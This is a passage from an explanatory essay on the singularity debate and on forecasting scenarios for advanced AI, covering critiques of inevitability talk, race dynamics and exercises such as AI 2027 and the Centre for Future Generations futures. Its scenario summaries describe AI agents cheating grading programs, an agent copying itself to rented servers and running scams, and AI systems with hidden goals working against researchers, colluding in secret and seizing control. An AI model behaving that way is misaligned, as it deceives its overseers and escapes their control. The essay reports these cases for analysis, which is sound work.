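Better data could narrow the disagreement, but the companies hold most of it. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The best test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but this would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Chan and colleagues go further and want governments to consider requiring standard reports, because companies use their newest systems internally first and an acceleration could be well under way before outsiders had a new model to test.

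## Has talk of a singularity made one future seem inevitable?

Some critics worry more about how the singularity forecast affects people than about whether it is accurate. They think years of such talk have made one future look certain, so companies and governments prepare for it without asking whether they want it. That could be a serious problem even if the forecast were right.

The critics are right that several leading figures in AI have called the outcome unstoppable. They have much less evidence that this talk set off the race to build advanced AI, or that it drew attention away from harms AI already causes. By 2026, some who expected the fastest progress were arguing that the industry could slow down.

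### Believers and doubters

Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, begin *Making AI Inevitable* in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement in which many prominent researchers ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the world to take such warnings seriously because they came from the scientists who had designed the technology.

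Fisher and Severini object that Guterres treated the experts as if they agreed. The experts obviously disagreed about whether advanced AI would be good or bad. They also disagreed about whether it would transform society at all, which got less attention even though that question comes first logically.

The two political scientists call people who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and people who doubt it "skeptics". They then divide each camp by how it handles uncertainty.

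| | Transformationalists | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | The transformation is inevitable (Vinge, Kurzweil) | Nobody can usefully predict technology over the long term (the philosopher Margaret Boden) |
| **Weak** | The transformation is likely, if current trends last and superintelligence is feasible (the philosopher Nick Bostrom) | Long-range prediction is possible, but believers use the wrong model (Modis) |

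The labels are not mirror images. A strong transformationalist is certain about the future, whereas a strong skeptic thinks nobody can know it.

Their most interesting criticism concerns Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts, from which he concluded that human-level machine intelligence was likely by the middle of the century. But Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. People who already took the singularity seriously were probably more likely to be asked and to answer, so Bostrom's probabilities may have rested partly on the arguments he had rejected.

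This is a good objection to those surveys, but it doesn't apply as well to later ones. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at the main AI conferences. Together, they gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When Grace's team asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the 50 per cent date was 2116. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, but the answers are 69 years apart. Technical knowledge doesn't determine these dates, which is Fisher and Severini's main point.

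### Can evidence settle the disagreement?

Three questions divide the camps, according to Fisher and Severini, and none has an answer that science could prove.

The first question is whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether we would recognise it. Philosophers such as John Searle have argued that machines only manipulate symbols and never understand them. Others point to the frame problem, the difficulty of identifying what is relevant in a situation without first listing everything that isn't. Fisher and Severini conclude that whether something counts as intelligent depends partly on the observer. That may be true, but forecasters don't need to settle it. Good's loop requires a machine that can do an AI researcher's work, and we can check for that without deciding whether the machine thinks.

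They also ask how far back and how far ahead a forecaster should look. Kurzweil starts from the Big Bang, while the economist Daron Acemoglu declined to estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead. There is no agreed method for studying very long histories, which is a good reason to distrust both Kurzweil's curves and Modis's. This problem doesn't affect Good's argument, which doesn't depend on a long history.

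In Fisher and Severini's account, technology's path depends on how quickly bottlenecks multiply relative to innovations. If bottlenecks multiply faster, progress stagnates. If the two keep pace, growth is steady. If innovations multiply faster, each one makes the next easier, and the result is a singularity.

This is close to the return to research effort that Chan and colleagues discuss. Estimates of it are poor, but better data would improve them, so the third question looks like an ordinary empirical one. Fisher and Severini are right that nobody has proved an answer, but they go too far in suggesting that proving one is impossible.

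They think transformationalists have a lot to prove, because they have to defend a position on all three questions. Those who call the transformation inevitable have much more to prove than those who call it likely. Fisher and Severini accept this, and say the weaker position is difficult but not impossible to defend.

### Does belief start a race?

Fisher and Severini's boldest claim is that if advanced AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. People who think it is coming want to be first, so states and companies "stop at nothing" to build it.

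They argue for this but don't test it. They credit the idea to Vinge, who was himself reasoning about how rivals would behave, and they don't examine how any company or government made its decisions.

Under certain conditions, the belief that a rival will build a technology first can start a race, even if neither company wants one. Suppose a company rates the harm of coming second at 100 and the harm of the extra accidents from hurrying at 60. If it sees a 50 per cent chance that a rival will build the technology first while it holds back, its expected loss from holding back is 50, so it waits. If it sees a 90 per cent chance, the expected loss is 90, so it hurries. The rival notices and hurries too.

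But the same calculation shows that believing AI is coming isn't enough to justify racing. If the company lost only 40 by coming second, hurrying would never be worthwhile, however certain it was that AI was coming. Racing therefore also depends on how much people think the winner gains, and someone can expect AI to transform the world without expecting the first company to keep the gains.

A May 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk is a good example of the reasoning that Fisher and Severini describe. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI that December, and the email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

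However, an email to a potential backer isn't a neutral record of motives, and companies also race for ordinary commercial reasons. They competed just as hard to build search engines and smartphones, which nobody expected to bring about a singularity. To separate the two motives, a researcher would have to compare companies that face the same market but hold different beliefs about where AI is heading.

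A mistaken belief in a race can start a project that outlasts the belief, as happened with the atomic bomb. American and British scientists hurried partly because they feared Germany would build one first. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was not close to having a bomb, but the American work continued. This precedent doesn't show that AI companies would have behaved differently if Vinge and Kurzweil had never written about the singularity.

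### How imagined futures reach governments

The sociologist Sheila Jasanoff uses the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a group's shared picture of a desirable future that science and technology are supposed to deliver. The group performs this picture in public and builds it into its institutions. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) applied the idea to AI risk. They chose one manifesto from each of three groups and compared what the texts said about the future, social order, science, and how much people can still change.

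| Text | What will happen | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Superintelligent AI wipes out humanity | Governments jointly build an "off switch" for its development |
| *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen | Technology and markets bring abundance | Regulators and pessimists get in the way |
| *Research Philosophy*, from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) | AI deepens existing inequality | Communities resist and take part in the research |

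Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three groups present the future as largely fixed, though they agree on almost nothing else. But every row of the table has an "unless". A doctor who says that an infection will kill a patient without antibiotics isn't a fatalist. MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR each think that people can change the outcome and are trying to persuade them to do so. Each text does offer very few remedies, which is fair to criticise. The choice of manifestos also made Oldenburg and Papyshev's finding likely, since people usually write a manifesto to say that everything depends on doing what they recommend.

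Oldenburg and Papyshev then look for similar assumptions in the policies of the European Union and five countries. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into risk classes in advance. A 2023 US executive order applied extra rules to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as if danger grew with computing power. A 2025 order treats AI as a contest for global leadership.

These are only similarities, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they don't know how the ideas reached policymakers. They suggest that later researchers interview the people involved. The similarities may have simpler explanations. The EU was already sorting medical devices into risk classes in the 1990s, and a regulator might choose computing power because it is one of the few things about a model that anyone can measure beforehand.

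Better evidence comes from a study they cite, in which Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach (2022) compared the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four strategies described AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach also explained how such claims can lock a country in, because a government that has invested and made promises then needs results. Still, a government can think that AI will inevitably spread through its economy without expecting machines to design their successors. Narayanan and Kapoor hold roughly that view.

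Oldenburg and Papyshev want governments to try out rules on a small scale, record the harms that actually occur, compensate the victims and revise the rules, instead of relying on fixed visions. They compare this to nuclear regulation, which improved after accidents such as Three Mile Island. They acknowledge that the comparison is weak because there might be no chance to revise anything if a machine took control, and they leave that problem open.

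*AI Narrative Breakdown: A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) offers no new data but is a good analysis of how people talk about AI. Saying that AI takes jobs makes it sound like a force of nature, although managers decide whom to dismiss. Similarly, a city might ask an AI system for the best possible street plan. The answer depends on how the planners weigh parking against the safety of cyclists, which is still a political choice but is harder to see in the system's settings.

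Rehak's technical claims have held up less well. Rehak classes every existing AI system, including large language models, as useful only for a specific task. A reader of the paper would not expect a single model to pass law exams, write software and solve olympiad problems. Rehak's prediction that AI will bring neither salvation nor extinction depends partly on that classification, but the point about managers doesn't, because they would still choose whom to dismiss even if the machines were superhuman.

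### Remote futures and present harms

Before he wrote about the singularity, Nordmann attacked a similar habit in debates about nanotechnology. An author begins by saying that if tiny machines could assemble goods out of atoms, then society must prepare for an age of abundance. By the end, the author has dropped the "if", and the preparation looks urgent although nobody has shown that the machines are possible. *Against nanoethics*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, describes the result as a false impression of inevitability.

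If a future depends on three steps, and each has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, that future has a 12.5 per cent chance of coming about. Modest precautions may well be sensible at those odds, but rebuilding an economy around that future would not be. Nordmann is right that dropping the "if" leads people to do too much, though ignoring a 12.5 per cent chance would lead them to do too little.

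In his later essay, Nordmann suggests why experts let such claims pass. Researchers are sceptical of extraordinary claims in their own subject. But in a large project that combines, say, electronics and physiology, they have to take claims from each other's subjects on trust, and they all want the project to be funded.

He also thinks that moral attention is scarce, so time spent on remote futures takes attention away from present problems. In *Ethics, speculation, and values*, Roache (2008) replied that a ban on speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* adds that speculation can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise overlook.

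Nordmann's own test, examining the "if" before acting on the "then", also gives a different result for AI than for nanotechnology. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, while general-purpose atomic assemblers still don't exist.

Ugar (2025), in *On the "bullshit" of the intelligent explosion and singularity discourse*, still argues that talk of a singularity distracts ethicists from problems like algorithmic bias and discrimination. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less worried about immediate harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their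 greater concern.

This is good evidence that readers can worry about both, but it is little evidence about university departments or ministries, which have limited time and money. A philosopher who spends a year on superintelligence can't spend the same year on biased hiring software. Whether that is a mistake depends on how likely and how bad each problem is, so critics who call superintelligence a distraction still need to argue about the forecast.

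### Religion and nonsense

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Grba (2025) repeats an old nickname for the singularity, "the rapture of the geeks", which refers to the Christian belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. He sees the singularity as a fantasy of omnipotence and immortality that fuses religion with a love of technology. Some of Kurzweil's own statements fit this comparison. He calls the singularity our destiny, and Fisher and Severini note that he answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

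The singularity forecast does resemble religious belief, but an idea can appeal to people for religious reasons and still be true. In 1931, Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest, proposed that the universe had begun from a single "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the idea, partly because it sounded like Genesis. Most physicists accepted the idea after radio astronomers reported, in 1965, the faint radiation that such a beginning should have left behind.

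The resemblance can weaken the evidence from how many people believe in a singularity. If people would believe in it whatever the facts were, because they hope it will save them from death, then their number is little evidence that it will happen. Their arguments are still as good or bad as before, so Thorstad, who attacks the assumptions about growth, makes a much stronger case than critics who attack the tone.

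If hope of being saved by AI shapes people's predictions, they should tend to predict that it will arrive just before they expect to die. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for this pattern in a collection of past predictions of human-level AI and did not find it. They found a different reason to distrust the predictions, because more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

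Other critics call the idea of a singularity incoherent. They argue that if the word means that something becomes infinite, it describes nothing in nature. If it is a metaphor for very fast change, the same data fit an S-curve just as well. If it means neither, they consider the term empty and think we should drop it.

This argument works better against the word "singularity" than against the claims people make with it. The claim that AI will pack years of progress into months describes a finite change, and it is clear and possible to check. It is coherent even though past data don't settle whether it will happen. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes roughly this position. It replies to the philosophical critics that the most extreme take-offs are highly improbable, but that AI could still improve itself fast enough to matter for safety.

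### A change of words

By then, many people in the field had stopped using the word or used it less. In 2013, the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose manifesto Oldenburg and Papyshev later analysed. The following year, Bostrom used "superintelligence" in the title of his book. Fisher and Severini think the apparent mysticism of Kurzweil's account gave others a reason to avoid his language. Most economists avoided it too, and wrote about automation, wages and productivity.

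The newer terms don't all mean the same thing:

| Term | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Singularity | Change becomes too fast or too strange for people beforehand to foresee |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI matches or surpasses people across a wide range of tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI greatly exceeds people in nearly every field |
| Transformative AI | AI changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did |

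Only "singularity" includes a claim about what people can foresee. AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability, and a machine could reach either one slowly. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so it could arrive without any machine that matches a person overall.

Fisher and Severini suspect that the old assumptions persist under the new terms, because believers in AGI often still expect exponential progress to continue. That is probably true of some believers, but the new terms make it easier to believe one part of the story without the rest. The word "singularity" has also come back. Altman published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025, months after Fisher and Severini described the movement as out of fashion.

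In September 2026, one of these terms became a diplomatic issue. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced on the 25th that the two countries would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Washington said both sides had agreed to the term. Beijing said that it valued Washington's use of it, but in its own statement a day later it called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Translation probably doesn't explain the difference, because Chinese has an ordinary word for superintelligence.

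This shows that vocabulary from futurist circles has reached the highest level of government, something Oldenburg and Papyshev could only infer from similarities. It doesn't show that American officials expect an intelligence explosion or that Chinese officials have ruled one out. The names suggest different agendas, since talks about superintelligence would naturally turn to losing control of machines, while talks about AI could just as well cover trade, weapons or faked videos. The topics discussed at the next exchange, due by November, will be better evidence than the names the two sides use for it.

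### People who expect it and want to slow it down

"Inevitable" can mean that nobody could stop something, or that it will happen unless somebody stops it. Vinge meant the first, and apparently so did Altman in 2015. Chalmers meant something closer to the second, since his argument allows that people might decide not to build the machines. MIRI is even harder to fit into Fisher and Severini's table, because it is nearly certain about what superintelligent AI would do and for that reason wants governments to prevent anyone from building it.

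Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, seems to have moved from one meaning towards the other. In an April 2025 essay on understanding how AI models work, he called progress in AI inexorable, "driven by forces too powerful to stop", although he thought people could steer it. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July 2026, and people rarely ask for a slower pace unless they think someone can set it. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry, and he still wanted the industry to control how fast this went. In this essay he treats speed as something people can choose, which doesn't strictly contradict the earlier one, because a slower pace isn't a halt.

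He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk posted "Dario is right". Three men who run competing AI companies had publicly accepted that the speed of progress is a choice. This is strong evidence that people can expect rapid progress without thinking it inevitable.

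It is weaker evidence against Fisher and Severini's claim about competition. The only step Anthropic committed to on its own was bringing in evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators alone don't slow a company down. The other two steps would, but they depend on rivals and foreign governments, so each company can sincerely want a slower pace and still hurry while it waits for the others.

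The evaluators could matter more than they seem to, though. In the earlier example, the company hurried because it saw a 90 per cent chance that its rival would get there first. If evaluators trusted by both companies could report that the rival was holding back, and the company lowered its estimate to 50 per cent as a result, it would do better to wait.

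## How do recent scenario exercises treat the runaway case?

Recent scenario exercises nearly all include a future in which AI speeds up its own development, but most give no probability for it. Think tanks and government advisers usually compare it with several slower futures and look for policies that would help in all of them. *AI 2027* instead follows a single fast path month by month, so that readers can see exactly where they disagree.

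A set of futures is better for finding gaps in a plan, while a single path is better for testing whether each step of a runaway process makes sense. But a government deciding how much to spend on preparing for a runaway process also needs some idea of how likely it is.

### From 512 combinations to five futures

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, released one of the more careful sets of scenarios in July 2025. In *Advanced AI* (2025), Özcan, Juijn and colleagues arrange five futures on two axes. One axis runs from gradual progress to fast progress driven by automated research, and the other from a single dominant developer to many competing ones. They acknowledge that the axes are not precisely defined and that the futures' positions are approximate.

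The futures themselves didn't come from a two-by-two matrix. As the Centre for Future Generations explains in its notes on method, the team first listed 25 factors that could change major decisions, including a global recession and a Chinese move against Taiwan. It then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible:

- AI agents reliably carry out common office tasks of more than five steps.
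- AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times as fast.
- Safeguards prevent large-scale misuse.
- Developers can keep AI aligned with their goals even when people can no longer check its work.
- The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.
- One developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else.
- Anyone can download a very large model, known as an open-weight model.
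- The American and Chinese governments have both launched huge projects to win an AI race.
- At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits on AI development.

Each of these either happens or doesn't, which gives 2^9, or 512, combinations. The team threw out those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. The four rules it describes would leave 210, so the team relied on judgement to narrow these to about ten storylines. Twenty outside experts commented on drafts, and the final version has five futures with two endings each.

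The team's rule that an arms race is unrealistic without automated AI research looks wrong. The team reasoned that governments would probably not make AI a security priority without such research, but a government can race because it expects automated research or fears that a rival has it, as happened with the atomic bomb. The scenarios therefore leave out a harmful possibility, in which two countries race towards an intelligence explosion that never happens.

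The team also deliberately left out futures in which powerful open-weight models cause no large-scale misuse, which it thought were plausible but less useful to policymakers. The number of futures of each kind therefore can't indicate how likely that kind is. For example, three of the five involve automated research, but that doesn't make automated research 60 per cent likely. The team considered adding probabilities but decided against it.

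The threshold for automated research also falls well short of runaway growth. If AI tripled the speed of research and had no further effect, a doubling time of four months would fall to 40 days and stay there. The original 25 factors included a jump from half-automated research to superintelligence in under a month, but the team dropped this factor because they thought its main effect would be to raise the chance of misaligned AI. The nine remaining factors distinguish fast progress from slow progress, but not a limited burst from a runaway process.

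### What happens in the five futures

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* tells each future as a dated story that begins in mid-2025.

| Future | What drives it | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data runs out, and agents learn to cheat the programs that grade them | AI shares crash, but cheap assistants spread and people have time to adapt | A last huge training run succeeds, and people strip the safeguards from a rival's open-weight model |
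| Big AI | Agents are useful but need supervision, and five American firms dominate | Growth rises modestly, and Europe builds a competitive model | American firms suspend services in Europe during a fight over its rules |
| Diplomacy | An agent copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly from scams and theft, which frightens governments into cooperating | A treaty licenses advanced AI, and world growth reaches 7 per cent a year | Nobody can verify a pause, and by 2031 the US and China are drifting back into a race |
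| Arms race | The US and China run secret state-backed projects, and China steals American models | War over Taiwan, with strikes on data centres | A nuclear standoff, then a truce that nobody can fully check |
| Take-off | AI takes over AI research | Abundance, and a decision to slow down and reflect | AI systems with hidden goals seize control |

The take-off is fairly modest at first. By mid-2026, AI has doubled the pace of work on algorithms, but overall progress is only 1.5 times as fast because researchers lack the chips to run more experiments. By late 2027, agents have tripled the pace of research at the leading American and Chinese companies. By the summer of 2028, these companies have automated nearly all of their research. After that, the story gives no more figures for research speed and describes unemployment, hacking and a bioterrorist attack that governments barely contain.

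In the bad ending, the AI systems turn out to have goals that differ from people's and from one another's. They negotiate in secret for months, then build a successor that pursues a weighted compromise. By 2196, 220 million people live in comfortable enclosures that they are not allowed to leave. That number makes the outcome easier to picture, but it can't be defended as an estimate. The scenario also describes the successor's objectives as incomprehensible, which partly concedes Vinge's idea of an event horizon.

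The dates in Plateau have already proved wrong. In that scenario, progress has largely levelled off by late 2026, but Epoch's index kept rising steadily up to September. A plateau could still come later, so a planner using this scenario should assume later dates but keep the same mechanism.

The introduction contains a forecast, even though the futures have no assigned probabilities. It calls futures in which AI causes no disruption "unlikely" and rules out business as usual. That may well be right, but it needs the same evidence as any other claim about likelihood.

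### Policies for all five

In the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*, evaluators scored more than forty policies on urgency, difficulty, political prospects and performance across the five futures, then kept twenty. They rated six as very urgent:

- Unify Europe's capital markets, so that AI companies can raise more money there.
- Pay government AI experts nearly what industry pays.
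- Create zones with faster permits for data centres, because Europe hosts only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power.
- Use AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks.
- Fund research that makes models harder to misuse.
- Fund basic research on AI safety.

Unified capital markets would help Europe for different reasons in different futures. In Big AI and an arms race, they would help it build its own systems, and in a take-off they would help it raise money quickly. In Plateau, they would fund putting existing AI to use, which is less urgent. The evaluators also rated this policy as very difficult and gave it poor political prospects, so it may never be adopted even though it does well in every future.

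"Robust" here means that a group of evaluators thought a policy would help. The method also favours policies that are fairly useful in every future over policies that are vital in one. Suppose a broad policy is worth 2 points in all five futures, while a plan for shutting down an out-of-control training run is worth 50 points in a take-off and nothing otherwise. The broad policy does better in four of the five futures. But the emergency plan has the higher expected value if the probability of a take-off exceeds 4 per cent, so a planner can't compare the two policies' expected values without estimating that probability.

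### The path in *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three other co-authors in April 2025. They describe a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models gradually take over its research:

1. OpenBrain concentrates on models that are good at AI research. By early 2026, they make its progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast.
2. In January 2027, a model called Agent-2, which never stops training, triples the pace. China steals it the next month.
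3. In March, better memory and training methods produce Agent-3, which programs better than any person. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, but progress is only about four times as fast as it would be without AI, largely because the company is short of computing power for experiments.
4. By September, Agent-4 is better than any person at AI research itself. OpenBrain makes about a year's progress on algorithms every week.
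5. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. A whistleblower tells the press in October, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because China is only months behind. The next model wins people's trust, takes over much of the economy and makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. In 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and switches to models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a very small group controls the obedient superintelligent AI.

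The path depends most on the fourth step, when research goes from four times the normal pace to about fifty times in six months. This is consistent with Chan and colleagues' central estimate, under which each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If AI does all the research and that estimate holds throughout, the step takes a little over four months, but it is as uncertain as the estimate.

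The authors gave two main reasons for being so specific. Writing out the whole story made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and concrete predictions would let people check later who had been right. They wrote the race ending first, choosing at each point what seemed most plausible to them, then added the other ending to show how much the same start could lead to a more hopeful outcome.

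Their group, the AI Futures Project, later gave a third reason. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) announces a second scenario, about how the American government *should* act, and argues that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they make the world better. In the Diplomacy future, for example, a seemingly prudent agreement between the US and China not to release their most powerful models prevents academics and other countries' safety institutes from studying the systems they are trying to make safe. Someone listing the advantages of a ban could easily miss this drawback.

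This much detail can also mislead. When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for these events, but their median dates were later. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 per cent to 2027, 15 to 2028, 12 to 2029, 10 to 2030 and the rest to later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total probability first passes 50 per cent. Readers who took the title as a deadline thought the authors were more confident than they were.

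The two projects aren't fully independent either. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland advised the Centre for Future Generations, whose team used the computing estimates from *AI 2027* as an upper limit. In each project's bad ending, rival AI systems reach a settlement with each other at humanity's expense, but the resemblance is weak evidence that this outcome is likely, because the same people influenced both stories.

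### Grading the first year

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Its later estimates were between 70 and 90 per cent. A pace of 65 per cent would mean, for example, that a test score predicted to rise from 40 to 80 over the year reached only 66, a gain of 26 points instead of 40.

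Agent-3 appears 23 months after the scenario's publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, it would take about 35 months and appear in March 2028. At 70 to 90 per cent, it would appear between the middle of 2027 and the start of 2028. Progress a third slower than forecast would therefore delay Agent-3 by about a year, which is a small error for a forecast of this kind if the rest of the scenario holds.

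But we can't infer from the grade whether the rest of the scenario will hold. The events of 2025 mostly continued existing trends, and the self-improvement that makes the scenario controversial comes later. A forecaster who expected a plateau in 2028 could have earned the same grade for 2025. The authors also graded themselves and chose how to average quite different measures. Someone who gave more weight to economic effects than to benchmarks might get a different figure. Still, publishing a specific error is much better than the usual practice in this field, where people tend to remember their successes.

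In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal raised a more serious objection to the model behind the dates, arguing that a forecast should depend on what AI can do now. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the next doubling takes 4.5 months, that doubling and all later ones, however many, fit into 45 months. The horizon then becomes infinite on the same day whether today's systems can handle tasks of an hour or of a second. The group has since replaced the model.

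### Official scenarios

The British Government Office for Science published the most recent set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), in June. It updates scenarios that officials first developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. For the 2023 set, officials combined the extremes of five uncertainties in 32 ways, cut these to 13, and let the experts vote for the final five. The update uses six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation.

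Its five futures cover three speeds of progress:

- In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028, and AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. Slow Burn has weak adoption and few job losses. In Open Frontier, cheap open-weight models spread widely and so does misuse.
- In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. People stay involved in most work in the first, while in the second AI displaces a large share of office workers.
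- In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and decades of scientific breakthroughs happen in years.

In Slow Burn, liability, unreliability and public opposition hold back adoption, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But even in this scenario, AI is substantially more capable in 2030 than it is today. Progress doesn't stop at its 2026 level in any of the five scenarios, so a department that tests a policy only against this set assumes further progress without examining that assumption.

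The futures also leave out any response by the British government, so that officials can add their own policy and think through what would change. This works less well for Take-Off, the only very fast future, because its AI systems also have hidden goals and control critical infrastructure. If a policy fails there, officials can't easily tell whether the speed or the hidden goals caused the failure. The Centre for Future Generations avoided this problem by writing two endings for its own take-off scenario, one with mostly helpful AI and one without.

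The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, covers a wider range of futures. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe AI progress stalling, slowing, continuing or accelerating, with two variants of each. They found too little evidence to rule any out. The experts they consulted mostly expected progress to slow or continue, but with low confidence. Some found superintelligence by 2030 plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people even in several decades.

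These scenarios include numbers that readers can check. Hobbs and colleagues expect that, if progress continues at its 2025 pace, AI systems will be able to complete software tasks about 24 days long half of the time by mid-2030. That forecast already looks slow, because if the length of these tasks keeps doubling every four months, it will pass 24 days around the start of 2028, even if a day is counted as 24 hours.

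To model accelerating progress, they also make each doubling of the horizon take 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes seven months, the horizon becomes infinite after 70 months, around mid-2031. Their curve is therefore a runaway process in the strict sense. But they stop it in mid-2030 and give most of the results only as "more than a month", so a reader would hardly notice that the curve becomes infinite about a year later.

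Their comparison of accelerating progress to DNA sequencing is more helpful. New methods made sequencing costs fall faster than exponentially. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7 million in late 2007 to under $8,000 in late 2011, a roughly 900-fold drop in four years. The next fifteenfold drop took more than ten years. This is a good example of Max More's surge, and it happened without machines that designed better machines.

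The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries, gives much the same range. According to the report, AI progress through 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. The agreement is limited confirmation, because the report's writing team also advised Hobbs and colleagues on their paper.

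### What probabilities add

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, collects numerical forecasts from a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026, its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition is demanding because it requires AI to do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

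If that happens before 2100, the experts' median year for it is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. People often quote such dates without the condition. If an expert gives the event an 80 per cent chance of happening before 2100 and puts half of that chance before 2050, the chance by 2050 is 40 per cent, so the even-odds date is after 2050. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which is a good reason to treat these dates as too late.

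The panel has also estimated how likely AI progress is to be slow, moderate or rapid by 2030. In the slow case, AI is a useful assistant without transformative effects. In the rapid case, it outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. In results from November 2025, the average expert gave the slow case a 28 per cent chance and the rapid case 23 per cent, leaving about half for the moderate case.

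The institute asked what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030, so these figures aren't quite probabilities. Someone who was certain that the outcome would be ambiguous, and expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25 per cent without giving rapid progress any particular chance. The figures are still a reasonable guide to how seriously the experts take each case.

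They also describe how capable AI becomes, and AI could become very capable without a runaway process. But they still help with the earlier choice between a broad policy and an emergency plan. If we treat the 23 per cent as a rough probability, the emergency plan is worth more if at least about one in six of the rapid cases involves a take-off. A planner who accepts the 23 per cent but rejects the emergency plan would have to believe that the share is smaller than that.

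The exercises differ mainly in how many futures they cover and whether they give any numbers for likelihood:

| Exercise | Number of futures | Includes runaway growth? | Gives probabilities? | Intended user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Five, with two endings each | Yes, as self-improvement, without saying how far it accelerates | No | Policymakers, mainly in Europe |
| *AI 2027* | One path with two endings | Yes, as its main subject | Not for the path, though the authors forecast dates separately | Policymakers and the public |
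| Government Office for Science | Five | Partly, as very fast progress in Take-Off | No | British officials |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Four, with eight variants | Yes, as a curve that they stop in 2030 | No | Governments |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | A range from levelling off to dramatic acceleration | Yes, as one possibility | No | Governments |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Three levels of progress, plus dates for general AI | Not separately | Yes for general AI, and expected panel votes for the three levels | Policymakers and researchers |

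## Does imagining more futures improve forecasts and decisions?

Imagining more futures can help people make better plans even if it doesn't improve their forecasts. It may also make their forecasts worse, because picturing a future in detail tends to make it seem more likely. People who also learn to keep their probabilities consistent do somewhat better than people with no training.

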